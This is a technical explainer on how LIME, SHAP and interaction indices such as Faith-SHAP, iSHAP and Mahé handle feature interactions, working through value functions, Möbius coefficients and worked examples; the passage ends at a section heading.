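# Feature interactions in LIME and SHAP: linear surrogates, Faith-SHAP, SHAP-IQ and tree-based surrogates

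## Coalitions, removed features and the definition of an interaction

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input moved the model's output. The input might be a film review, with words as features, or a loan application, with income as one feature. The most widely used methods are LIME and SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which switches off random parts of the input and records the model's output for each altered copy. LIME then fits a short linear formula to those outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which treats features as players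 in a game and scores them with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. SHAP's scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a reference prediction made with no features known.

LIME and SHAP each produce one number per feature. Models often respond to features in combination, so researchers have built interaction indices, which also score pairs and larger groups. One such index is Faith-SHAP (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022).

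A list of single-word scores has no entry for the joint effect of a phrase such as "not bad". In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer, predicted positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch predicted negative with 97.6%. They explained the difference using a gradient-based measure of how word pairs act together. In the transformer, "not" and "bad" had a positive joint effect, although "bad" is a negative word. In the convolutional network, most of the pair effects were negative, including that of "movie" and "bad".

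A single-word explanation has no separate term for an interaction, so it assigns the effect to the individual words. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the inventors of LIME, gives an example in which LIME assigned "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad". A reader who applied that weight to another sentence would expect "not" to make it more positive too, but the same network almost always rated text containing "not good" as negative. The same problem arises with larger language models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-word methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, even though masking "never" alone turns the score from positive to negative.

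### From a model to a value function

Defining "in combination" precisely requires coalitions and a value function. A coalition is a set of features treated as present while the others are treated as absent. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in coalition S are present. It depends on both the model and the input, so each review has its own v. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, so the two words "not bad" have four and a six-word sentence has 64.

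Here are some invented scores for the two words, with positive numbers for positive sentiment:

- v(∅) = 0, with both words absent
- v({not}) = 0
- v({bad}) = −2
- v({not, bad}) = 1

The zero for "not" is realistic. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gives the example of the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" carries no sentiment on its own, so its value should be near zero, but it matters a great deal to the sentence.

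Most models cannot take an input with missing features, so the absent features have to be filled in, and three methods are common. Baseline removal replaces each absent feature with a fixed value, such as a blank token, a zero or the feature's average over the training data. Marginal removal samples the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones, and averages the model's output over the samples. Conditional removal also averages over samples, but draws them from the distribution of the absent features conditional on the values of the present ones.

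*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) brings 26 explanation methods into one framework, and all of them rest on a set function of this kind. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe the drawbacks of each option: baseline results depend heavily on the value chosen, marginal draws break the dependence between absent and present features, and conditional distributions are hard to estimate when there are many features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed independent features to make the computation manageable,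 which amounts to marginal removal. Marginal removal is now the most common choice, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026).

### The discrete derivative

Once v is fixed, the interaction of two features i and j is a matter of arithmetic. Take any coalition T that contains neither of them. The discrete derivative of the pair at T is

Δ({i, j}; T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

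The first two terms give the effect of adding j when i is already there. The last two, with their signs reversed, give the effect of adding j when i is missing. The formula subtracts the second effect from the first, so it is zero when j has the same effect with or without i. For "not bad", adding "bad" to "not" raises the score by 1 and adding it to nothing lowers the score by 2, so the formula gives 1 − 0 − (−2) + 0 = 3.

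*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) places the four coalitions at the corners of a rectangle and raises each corner to the height of its value. If a plane passes through all four points, the discrete derivative is zero and the model simply adds the effects of the two features. Otherwise, the size of the derivative measures how far the points depart from a plane.

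A positive derivative means that the presence of i raises the contribution of j, but its sign is easy to misread. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each score −2 alone but −3 together, because the second word adds little to the first. The derivative is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1, a positive interaction between two negative words. Tsang and colleagues objected to showing users such numbers and proposed scoring a pair by its whole joint effect, v({i, j}) − v(∅), which is −3 here. This score matches the reader's intuition about the words, but it would also be far from zero for two words whose effects the model just adds together, so it cannot detect an interaction. For detection, Tsang and colleagues kept the four-term difference.

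Larger groups follow the same pattern. For a group S, start with the total effect of adding all of S to T, and subtract the discrete derivatives of every smaller non-empty subgroup. What remains is the part that needs the whole group. Written out in terms of v, this becomes

Δ(S; T) = sum over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L),

where |S| is the number of features in S. For three features the full group enters with a plus sign, the three pairs with a minus, the three single features with a plus, and T alone with a minus. A group of s features takes 2^s values of v for each T, which is one reason why high-order interactions are expensive.

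### Möbius coefficients

The discrete derivative of a pair can change with T. Two words may interact strongly in a bare sentence and hardly at all once a third word has settled the matter. Setting T to the empty coalition removes that dependence and gives the Möbius coefficient:

m(S) = Δ(S; ∅) = sum over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L).

The term m(S) is the part of the value function v that appears only when all features in S are present together. For the empty set, m(∅) = v(∅).

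The coefficients of all subsets of S add up to v(S), so they rebuild the value function exactly. This follows from the derivative with T empty, where m(S) equals v(S) − v(∅) minus the coefficients of all smaller non-empty subsets of S. Rearranging gives v(S) as the sum of m(S), those coefficients and v(∅), which is the coefficient of the empty set. In the "not bad" example, the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, 0 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 3 for the pair, which add up to 1, the value of both words together.

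Tsai and colleagues describe the same fact in terms of simple games. A unanimity game for a group R has value 1 when every member of R is present and 0 otherwise, which is a logical AND over R. Any value function v is a weighted sum of such games, and the weights are the Möbius coefficients. These coefficients describe v completely, but there are too many to read, since 20 features have 1,048,576 of them. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of terms as the reason for wanting summaries such as the Shapley value.

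### Three games with two features

Three small functions of two on-off features, z1 and z2, cover most cases. For each function, both features are on in the input, and absent features take the baseline value 0.

| Game | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | m({1}) | m({2}) | m({1, 2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 + z2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z1 AND z2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
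| exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

In the sum, each feature adds 1 whether or not the other is on, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In the AND game, the output is 0 unless both features are on, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the whole output. Exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one feature is on, so each feature has a main effect (its own Möbius coefficient) of 1. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which cancels the two main effects when both features are on.

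Different logical functions can have the same interaction value. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that an OR with both inputs on and an AND with one input off have the same pairwise value. If each absent feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the four coalition values for OR at the input (1, 1) are 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4. For AND at the input (1, 0), they are 1/4, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the interaction is 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4. Either feature alone is enough to make the OR 1, whereas the second feature makes the AND 0 whatever the first feature is.

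### The Shapley value

The Shapley value summarizes v with one number per feature. When features are added one at a time in some order, each feature's credit is the change in v that its addition causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. SHAP values are Shapley values of a model's prediction.

"Not bad" has two orders. If "not" comes first, it earns 0 and "bad" then earns 1. If "bad" comes first, it earns −2 and "not" then earns 3. The averages are 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". For d features there are d! orders, and grouping them by the coalition S that precedes feature i gives the usual formula:

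φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Shapley value splits each interaction, measured by its Möbius coefficient m(S), equally among the features in the group S. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives that adding i to a coalition C changes v by the sum of m(S ∪ {i}) over all S ⊆ C. A group's coefficient therefore enters v only when its last member joins, and that member receives all of it. In a random order, each member is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value of i is the sum of m(S)/|S| over all groups S that contain i. In the AND game, each feature gets 1/2. In exclusive-or, each gets 1 − 2/2 = 0, the same score it would get for an input with both features off. Janizek and colleagues found the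 same problem in Integrated Gradients, another attribution method. Its scores were identical for the two inputs, and only the negative interaction distinguished them.

What recommends the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties, which game theorists call axioms:

- **Linearity.** If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs, and multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant.
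- **Symmetry.** Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).

Lloyd Shapley originally used three axioms. In the version given by the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, one axiom covers both dummy and efficiency by requiring that, if only the members of some coalition matter to the game, their scores add up to that coalition's value.

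### Interaction and correlation

People often say that features "go together" to mean either that they correlate or that they interact, which are unrelated. Correlation is a property of the data, such as large houses tending to have many rooms. Two features interact when the effect of one on the model's output depends on the value of the other, as when an extra room changes the predicted price by an amount that depends on the floor area. A model that multiplies floor area and number of rooms each by a constant and adds the results has no interaction between them, however strongly they correlate.

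A model can also have interactions between uncorrelated features. In one of their tests, Janizek and colleagues drew ten features independently and made the target a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions. A small neural network learned this target, with predictions that correlated with it at above 0.99.

An interaction also depends on the scale used for the model's output. Kang and colleagues explained the logit, the raw score that a classifier computes before turning it into a probability, whereas Oh explained the probability. Suppose two features each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. On the logit scale, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The probability is about 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction on the probability scale is about −0.28. It is negative because a probability that is already high cannot rise much further.

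Correlation between features can still affect the interaction scores through the removal method. Fumagalli and colleagues showed this for a linear model with two normally distributed features. Under baseline and marginal removal, the interaction is zero, as it should be for an additive model. Under conditional removal, it is generally non-zero if the features are correlated, because the present feature then carries information about the absent one.

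## How LIME's linear fit and single-feature SHAP values absorb interactions

LIME and SHAP both summarize a value function with a linear formula that has one coefficient per feature plus a constant. The fit spreads a pair's joint effect over the coefficients, the constant and the remaining error. The split depends on which coalitions the method samples and how it weights them.

### The LIME algorithm

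LIME first describes the input with on/off features that a person can read. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use one feature per distinct word, equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if LIME has deleted it. For images, they use one feature per superpixel, a patch of similar neighboring pixels, and 0 means LIME has painted the patch gray. The classifier may use different features, such as word embeddings or three color channels per pixel. Each on/off vector is a coalition S, and the classifier's output for the altered input is v(S) under baseline removal.

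To alter a text of d distinct words, LIME first draws the number of words to delete, with every number from one to d equally likely, and then draws which ones. Coalition sizes are therefore about equally common, but a particular coalition is drawn more often when fewer coalitions share its size. In a text of 20 distinct words, each of the 20 one-word deletions comes up about 9,000 times as often as each of the 184,756 ten-word deletions.

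Every altered copy z gets a weight π(z) that falls with its distance from the original. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, show that in the default version for text this weight depends only on the fraction t of words deleted:

π(z) = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)),

where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. A copy that lacks a tenth of the words has a weight of 0.98, one that lacks half of them 0.50, and one that lacks nine tenths 0.02.

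LIME then looks for the simple formula g that minimizes

sum over copies z of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f(z) is the classifier's output. The sum measures how badly g reproduces that output near the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The framework allows other kinds of g, such as decision trees, but the standard choice is linear: g(z) = w0 + w1z1 + … + wdzd. For linear formulas, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if at most K coefficients are non-zero and to infinity otherwise, which caps the explanation at K features. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

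Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses a spam filter for YouTube comments as an example. The filter, a deep decision tree, gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. Among five altered copies, the two that keep "channel!" also score 99%, and the three without it score 17%. LIME puts a large positive coefficient on "channel!" and zero on the other words it displays. A linear formula fits these copies exactly because their scores depend only on whether they keep "channel!".

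### Where the interaction goes

The AND game, which outputs 1 only if both features are on, has no such formula. If all four coalitions have equal weight, the best linear fit is

g(z) = −1/4 + z1/2 + z2/2.

The linear fit predicts −1/4 with both features off, 1/4 with only one on and 3/4 with both on. The true outputs are 0, 0 and 1, so the fit is off by 1/4 at every coalition. Its R², the share of the variation in the outputs that it reproduces, is 2/3.

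Any game with two features behaves the same way under equal weights. Each feature's coefficient equals its own Möbius coefficient plus half of the pair's. The constant is v(∅) minus a quarter of the pair's coefficient, and the fit is off by a quarter of the pair's coefficient, in absolute value, at every coalition. For "not bad", with Möbius coefficients of 0 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 3 for the pair, LIME's coefficients would be 1.5 and −0.5. "Not" has no effect alone, so its positive coefficient comes entirely from the pair. The constant is −0.75, so the linear fit predicts 0.25 for the full phrase, while the model's output is 1.

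In exclusive-or, both coefficients are 0, the constant is 1/2 and R² is 0. The explanation gives neither feature any weight, although together they determine the output completely. If they were two words in a longer text, the lasso would be unlikely to select either.

Unequal weights change the split. Suppose that each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by w, a number between 0 and 1, and let q = 1/(1 + w). Then q is the weighted share of copies in which a given feature is on. It is 1/2 when all weights are equal and approaches 1 as the kernel narrows around the input. The fit to the AND game becomes

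g(z) = −q² + q·z1 + q·z2.

With a very narrow kernel, both coefficients are 1 and the constant is −1. This formula is correct for the full input and for both copies that lack one feature. It predicts −1 when both features are off, but that copy is so far from the full input that it has almost no weight in the fit.

For "not bad", the coefficients are 3q for "not" and 3q − 2 for "bad". As the kernel narrows, the coefficient for "bad" rises from −0.5 to 1, changing sign when each deleted word halves the weight. Either sign is defensible, because "bad" raises the score from 0 to 1 when "not" is present but lowers it on average over copies with and without "not".

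Researchers have seen such reversals in practice. In one text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) saw a LIME coefficient change sign for a model trained on wine data. Molnar considers the choice of neighborhood LIME's biggest problem, because nobody has a good way to set the kernel width.

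If v had no interactions, a linear formula would fit it exactly under any weights, so the coefficients would not depend on the kernel. The same is true of LIME for tabular data, where Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the coefficients of additive models simplifies to one without the kernel width. A coefficient that changes with the width by more than sampling noise is therefore evidence of an interaction, provided that LIME draws many samples and keeps the same features throughout.

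### Exact results for text and tables

Real texts have more than two words, and LIME does not weight their coalitions equally. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they derived formulas for those values. The values are linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. This lets them analyze complicated models as combinations of simple ones, such as a model that outputs 1 if r particular words are all present and 0 otherwise.

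For a long text and a wide kernel, the formulas give each of the r words a coefficient of about 6/((r + 1)(r + 2)) and every other word a coefficient near zero. The coefficient for each of the r words is 1 when r = 1, 1/2 when r = 2, 0.3 when r = 3 and 0.2 when r = 4.

One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test models returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". If z1, z2 and z3 indicate the presence of these three words in that order, the model is z1 + z2z3 − z1z2z3. Adding up the approximate coefficients gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for "food" and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for each of the other two words. In 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the measured coefficients agreed with the exact theory, and "food" received the most weight. Mardaoui and Garreau regard this as good behavior because LIME finds the words that matter. However, the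 coefficients do not show that "about" has an effect only when "everything" is present and "food" is absent.

For tables of numbers, LIME cuts each feature's range into bins, by default four with equal shares of the data. The on/off feature is 1 when a sampled value falls in the same bin as the input's value. LIME draws each feature's bin independently, with all four equally likely, so a given feature is on in only a quarter of the samples.

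Garreau and von Luxburg derived the coefficients for models that are products of single-feature functions. The simplest case is a model that outputs 1 only if r features all fall in the input's bins. With a wide kernel, each of the r features gets a coefficient of (1/4)^(r−1), which is 1/4 for a pair and 1/16 for a group of three. The default kernel gives a similar result, with a coefficient of 0.26 for each member of a pair when there are ten features. Most of the interaction ends up in the error, and R² is 0.4 for the pair and 1/7 for the group of three. A strong three-way rule can therefore look like three weak features. Small coefficients also have other causes. In a purely linear model of evenly spread data, Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the coefficients of a centrally placed input to almost zero by using five bins instead of four.

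Decision trees and random forests are sums of such products, because each leaf of a tree covers a box in the feature space. Garreau and von Luxburg used this to explain a stranger error. They trained a small tree on a function of two features that is flat except for one bump, and ran LIME at three inputs. The coefficients were correctly high at the input near the bump, but the first feature's coefficient was also high at the other two inputs, which were far from the bump, where the tree's output is flat.

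The formulas show why. If a model outputs 1 in one cell of the grid and 0 elsewhere, and an input shares that cell's bin for feature 1 but not for feature 2, changing feature 1 alone leaves the output at 0. But LIME averages over samples from every bin of feature 2, including the one where feature 1 matters. With a wide kernel, feature 1 therefore gets a coefficient of 1/4, the same as for an input inside the cell, and feature 2 gets −1/12. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artifacts to be less visible with many features, because inputs rarely line up with a distant bump in the model's output. They suggest using a distance based on the actual values and not only the bins.

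### Local linearity and on/off features

The usual defense of a linear explanation is that any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. For example, if x1 and x2 both rise from 1 to 1.1, their product rises by 0.21. The linear approximation gives 0.20, and the interaction contributes the remaining 0.01. If both rise only to 1.01, the product rises by 0.0201, the linear approximation gives 0.0200, and the interaction contributes 0.0001. Making the step ten times smaller therefore makes the interaction's contribution a hundred times smaller.

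An on/off feature such as a word can't be changed in small steps, so deleting two words produces their full interaction. A narrower kernel leaves v unchanged and shifts the weight to copies that lack a single feature. In the limit, each coefficient becomes v(all features) − v(all features except i), which equals the sum of the Möbius coefficients of every group that contains i. The coefficients together therefore include a pair's interaction twice and a triple's three times, once for each member. In the AND game, the two coefficients add up to 2, although the output rises by only 1. In an OR game, where either of two features is enough, both coefficients are 0 because removing one feature changes nothing.

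The same objection applies to LIME's default treatment of numerical features, because it bins them into on/off features. Molnar adds that LIME samples tabular data around the center of the training data rather than around the input. The defense is somewhat stronger if users turn binning off. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a proof that LIME's explanations are then close to those of gradient-based methods.

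Very narrow kernels also cause practical problems. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee requires a number of samples that grows with exp(10/ν²). LIME's default implementation also includes a small ridge penalty, which pulls all coefficients towards zero. The penalty has little effect with 5,000 samples and ordinary weights, but it dominates the fit once nearly all the weights are tiny. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, the coefficients went to zero as the kernel width did.

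Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model can be so non-linear, even near the input, that no linear explanation is faithful. They proposed measuring the fit on the samples and showing the result to the user. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of models for energy systems, measures the fit with a local R². It also repeats each explanation ten times to check its stability, and attributes the good results to smooth, nearly linear decision boundaries.

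A high R² does not rule out an interaction, although a low one is a useful warning. For the AND game, R² is 2q/(1 + q). If removing each feature divides a copy's weight by nine, q is 0.9 and R² is 0.95, even though the whole output is an interaction. Coefficients that stay the same across runs are even weaker evidence against an interaction, since with enough samples LIME returns coefficients of zero for exclusive-or on every run.

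### KernelSHAP as the same regression

Lundberg and Lee asked whether some choice of weights and penalty would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. They found one that does. It has no complexity penalty, and the weight of a coalition with s of the d features is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or three features has a weight of 1/4 and a coalition of two has 1/8. For the empty and the full coalition, the formula divides by zero. These two weights are infinite, which forces the fit to match v(no features) and v(all features) exactly. In practice, the program imposes both conditions as constraints and fits the rest. Lundberg and Lee called the method KernelSHAP.

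LIME's kernel gives the most weight to coalitions close to the full input, whereas the Shapley kernel treats small and large coalitions alike. Sarpong and Commey describe KernelSHAP as a special case of LIME and point out that LIME's kernel does not satisfy the Shapley axioms. Efficiency is the easiest axiom to check. LIME's equal-weight formula for the AND game gives 3/4 for the full input, where the model gives 1.

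KernelSHAP computes this value correctly. For the AND game, the constant must be 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 1. The two single-feature coalitions have equal weight, so the best fit is 1/2 and 1/2. The formula matches the model on the empty and full coalitions, but it still has an error at each single-feature coalition, where it predicts 1/2 and the model gives 0.

The Möbius coefficients put LIME and SHAP on one scale. If LIME samples features independently and each is on with weighted share q, the coefficient of feature i is

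sum over groups T that contain i of q^(|T| − 1) · m(T).

The SHAP value of i, as the previous section derived, is

sum over groups T that contain i of m(T) / |T|.

Averaging q^(|T| − 1) evenly over q from 0 to 1 gives 1/|T|. A SHAP value is therefore an average of LIME coefficients over fits that range from those dominated by nearly empty coalitions to those dominated by nearly full ones. It does not depend on a kernel width, but it still merges every interaction into the scores of single features.

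| Model | LIME, equal weights | R² of that fit | LIME, very narrow kernel | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (z1 + z2)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| z1 AND z2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| exclusive-or | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| "not bad" | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.53 | 3, 1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| z1 AND z2 AND z3 | 1/4 each | 3/7 | 1 each | 1/3 each |

### Different models with the same SHAP values

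The models in the first two rows of the table have identical SHAP values and the same outputs on the empty and full inputs, so a SHAP explanation cannot distinguish them. But when one feature is missing, the output of (z1 + z2)/2 falls to 1/2, while that of the AND game falls to 0. A user therefore cannot tell from the SHAP values whether removing one of the two features would be enough to reverse a decision.

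Many other models also have identical SHAP explanations. With ten features, the value function v has 1,024 values, while a SHAP explanation has 11 numbers (the ten scores and the constant). The value function can therefore change in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any of those numbers.

In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) formalized this loss of information as a theorem. Given a class of models, SHAP values are enough to settle every hypothesis about which model produced the explanation only if no model in the class has interactions. From this they derived a practical test, which is to train a generalized additive model (a sum of functions of one feature each) on the same data as the black box. If the additive model is as accurate as the black box, SHAP explanations on that data are generally trustworthy. If it is much less accurate, users should be wary of them.

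The gap was large on photographs of birds. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, identified the correct species out of 200 in 65.0% of cases. An additive version, which processed each image patch separately and summed the results, was right for 33.2%. Letting it use blocks of three by three patches raised this to only 46.8%, which suggests that the full network relies on larger or more distant combinations. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a different additive design might do better, so part of the gap may come from the architecture.

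On two tabular datasets, models with interactions slightly outperformed a neural network. In predicting the type of tree cover on a plot of land, the network was 80.4% accurate, an additive model was 72.4% accurate, and a model with a few low-order interactions was 82.2% accurate. In predicting hourly demand for rental bikes, the normalized squared error was 6.6% for the network, 17.4% for the additive model, and 6.2% for the additive model with interactions. The important interaction in the bike data was between the hour and whether it was a working day.

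The test can also miss interactions that the black box uses, because equal accuracy shows only that the task doesn't require them. Enouen and Liu also mention a more direct check, which is to train the additive model to reproduce the black box's predictions.

### Adding interaction terms to the local model

LIME's objective does not require a linear g. If g also includes the term z1z2, it fits the AND game exactly, with coefficients of 0 for z1, 0 for z2 and 1 for z1z2. However, a review with 35 distinct words has 595 pairs and 6,545 triples, which is too many terms to read or to estimate from 5,000 samples.

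Some LIME variants model interactions only between pairs of features. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists one that fits a quadratic formula, and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists Q-LIME, which also fits one. A feature coded as 0 or 1 equals its own square, so a quadratic formula can add only products of pairs. Other variants replace the formula with tree-based models. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a neural form of decision tree, and *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, 2025) uses ordinary trees and forests. *SAILS* (2026) fits additive models to the local effects of a black box, interval by interval, to find interacting pairs and show what form each interaction takes. It is less reliable when features are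 strongly correlated or interact in groups of three or more.

Mahé (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *CAN I TRUST YOU MORE?*) searches for groups of interacting features of any size. It samples altered copies of the input, as LIME does, and trains a small neural network on them. Features that interact must feed into a shared hidden unit of this network, so Mahé follows the strong weights from the inputs to shared hidden units and ranks the groups it finds. It keeps LIME's linear formula and adds one small network for each of the top groups, trained on the linear formula's remaining error. It stops adding groups when the fit on held-out copies no longer improves much.

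In one example, a sentiment classifier read the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland". The linear formula had an R² of 0.62. Adding the group "not, bad" raised it to 0.75, adding "not, bad, bland" to 0.92, and adding a fourth word, "film", to 0.93. Across sentences in which Mahé detected interactions, the average squared error on held-out copies fell from 0.101 with the linear formula to 0.056 with one group and 0.024 with all the groups. For an image classifier, the error fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.25 to 0.16.

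Tsang and colleagues also checked that the groups correspond to something in the classifier. They reversed the sign of an interaction's effect on a single sentence and retrained the classifier on altered copies of that sentence. The sign then also flipped in almost all other sentences with the same interaction, and test accuracy fell by an average of 1.5%. In a separate test, crowd workers compared explanations of 40 sentences. For 65% of the sentences, the majority preferred the explanation with an interaction, but the test did not measure whether it helped them understand the classifier better.

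Mahé's scores can understate interactions, because the method freezes the linear coefficients before it adds any groups. The single features keep the share of the interaction that the linear fit assigned to them, and the group gets only the remainder. In the AND game with equal weights, each feature would keep 1/2 and the pair would score 1/4 at the full input, although the pair's Möbius coefficient is 1. These scores and the constant of −1/4 still add up to the correct total. Tsang and colleagues also give no guarantee that the search finds the correct groups.

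iSHAP, from Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, adds no terms on top of the single features. It divides the features into groups that do not overlap and gives each group one score. With v shifted so that v(∅) = 0, it looks for the division that minimizes

(f(x) − sum of v(S) over the groups S)² + λ · (number of pairs that share a group).

If the two features in the AND game stay separate, each has a value of 0, which misses the output of 1 and gives an error of 1. Grouping them removes the error but adds a penalty of λ, so iSHAP groups them if λ is below 1. To limit the search, iSHAP first averages each pair's discrete derivative over random coalitions and tests statistically whether the average differs from zero. Features can share a group only if they are connected by a chain of pairs whose average differs from zero under this test. A greedy version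 starts with single features and repeatedly makes the merger that helps most. Finally, iSHAP treats each group as one player and computes the groups' Shapley values.

Xu and colleagues tested how well the explanations predict the model's output on new inputs. They built new inputs by taking each feature at random from one of two existing inputs, then compared the sum of the corresponding scores with the model's output. On a credit dataset, R² was about 0.9 for iSHAP and between 0.6 and 0.7 for SHAP, LIME and a method that scores every subset of features. All the methods were nearly perfect for linear models, as expected, because linear models have no interactions.

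A medical example shows how absorbing an interaction can change a single feature's score. Xu and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,540 hospitalized Covid-19 patients and explained its prediction that a 55-year-old with hypertension and diabetes would survive. According to SHAP, hypertension raised the predicted chance of survival by 7.1 percentage points, even though it is a known risk factor. iSHAP put age, hypertension and diabetes in one group with a strong positive interaction. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that both conditions lower the predicted chance of survival across the whole dataset, but much less for a patient who is young relative to the others. SHAP had included part of this positive interaction in the score for hypertension.

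Non-overlapping groups are easy to read but restrictive. If feature 2 interacts separately with features 1 and 3, iSHAP must either group all three or split one of the interacting pairs. Xu and colleagues name multiple interactions per feature as future work. The pairwise test can also miss an interaction whose sign varies. For example, if a model outputs 1 when an odd number of three features is on, the discrete derivative of any pair is −2 when the third feature is off and 2 when it is on. These values average to zero, so iSHAP would leave all three features separate.

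## Extending the Shapley value from features to groups

An interaction index scores every group of features up to a maximum size k, so a feature can belong to many scored groups. With four features and k = 2, the explanation consists of four single-feature scores and six pair scores. The Shapley axioms determine the scores completely only when k = 1. For larger k, researchers have proposed several indices that disagree even on very small games.

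One such game has four features and outputs 1 if all four are present and 0 otherwise. Its only non-zero Möbius coefficient is 1, for the full group. An explanation with maximum order 2 has no entry for a group of four, so it has to represent that effect through single features and pairs.

### Why the four axioms are no longer enough

Tsai and colleagues restate the Shapley axioms for groups. Linearity is unchanged. Symmetry now means that if features i and j make the same difference to every coalition, replacing i with j in a group does not change the group's score. Under the dummy axiom, if a feature never changes the output, it and every group containing it score zero. Efficiency requires the scores of all single features and groups of up to k features to add up to v(all features) − v(no features).

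For single features, a short proof shows that only one rule satisfies the axioms. Any value function is a weighted sum of AND games, so by linearity the scores in those games determine the scores in every other game. In an AND game over r features, the dummy axiom gives every other feature zero, symmetry gives the r members equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to 1, so each member gets 1/r.

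With pairs included, the same argument stops one step short. In the four-feature game, symmetry gives every feature the same score a and every pair the same score b, and efficiency requires

4a + 6b = 1.

This one equation doesn't determine both the score per feature and the score per pair. One solution is 1/4 per feature and 0 per pair, which is the SHAP explanation with six zeros added. Others are 0 per feature and 1/6 per pair, or −1/4 per feature and 1/3 per pair.

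Suppose an index satisfies all four axioms, and each group's score is split equally among its members. Each feature's shares then add up to a value that satisfies the four single-feature axioms, so it must be the feature's SHAP value. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) calls this kind of agreement between orders hierarchical efficiency. Indices that satisfy all four axioms therefore differ only in how they divide a feature's SHAP value between its own score and the scores of the groups that contain it.

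### SII and the recursive axiom

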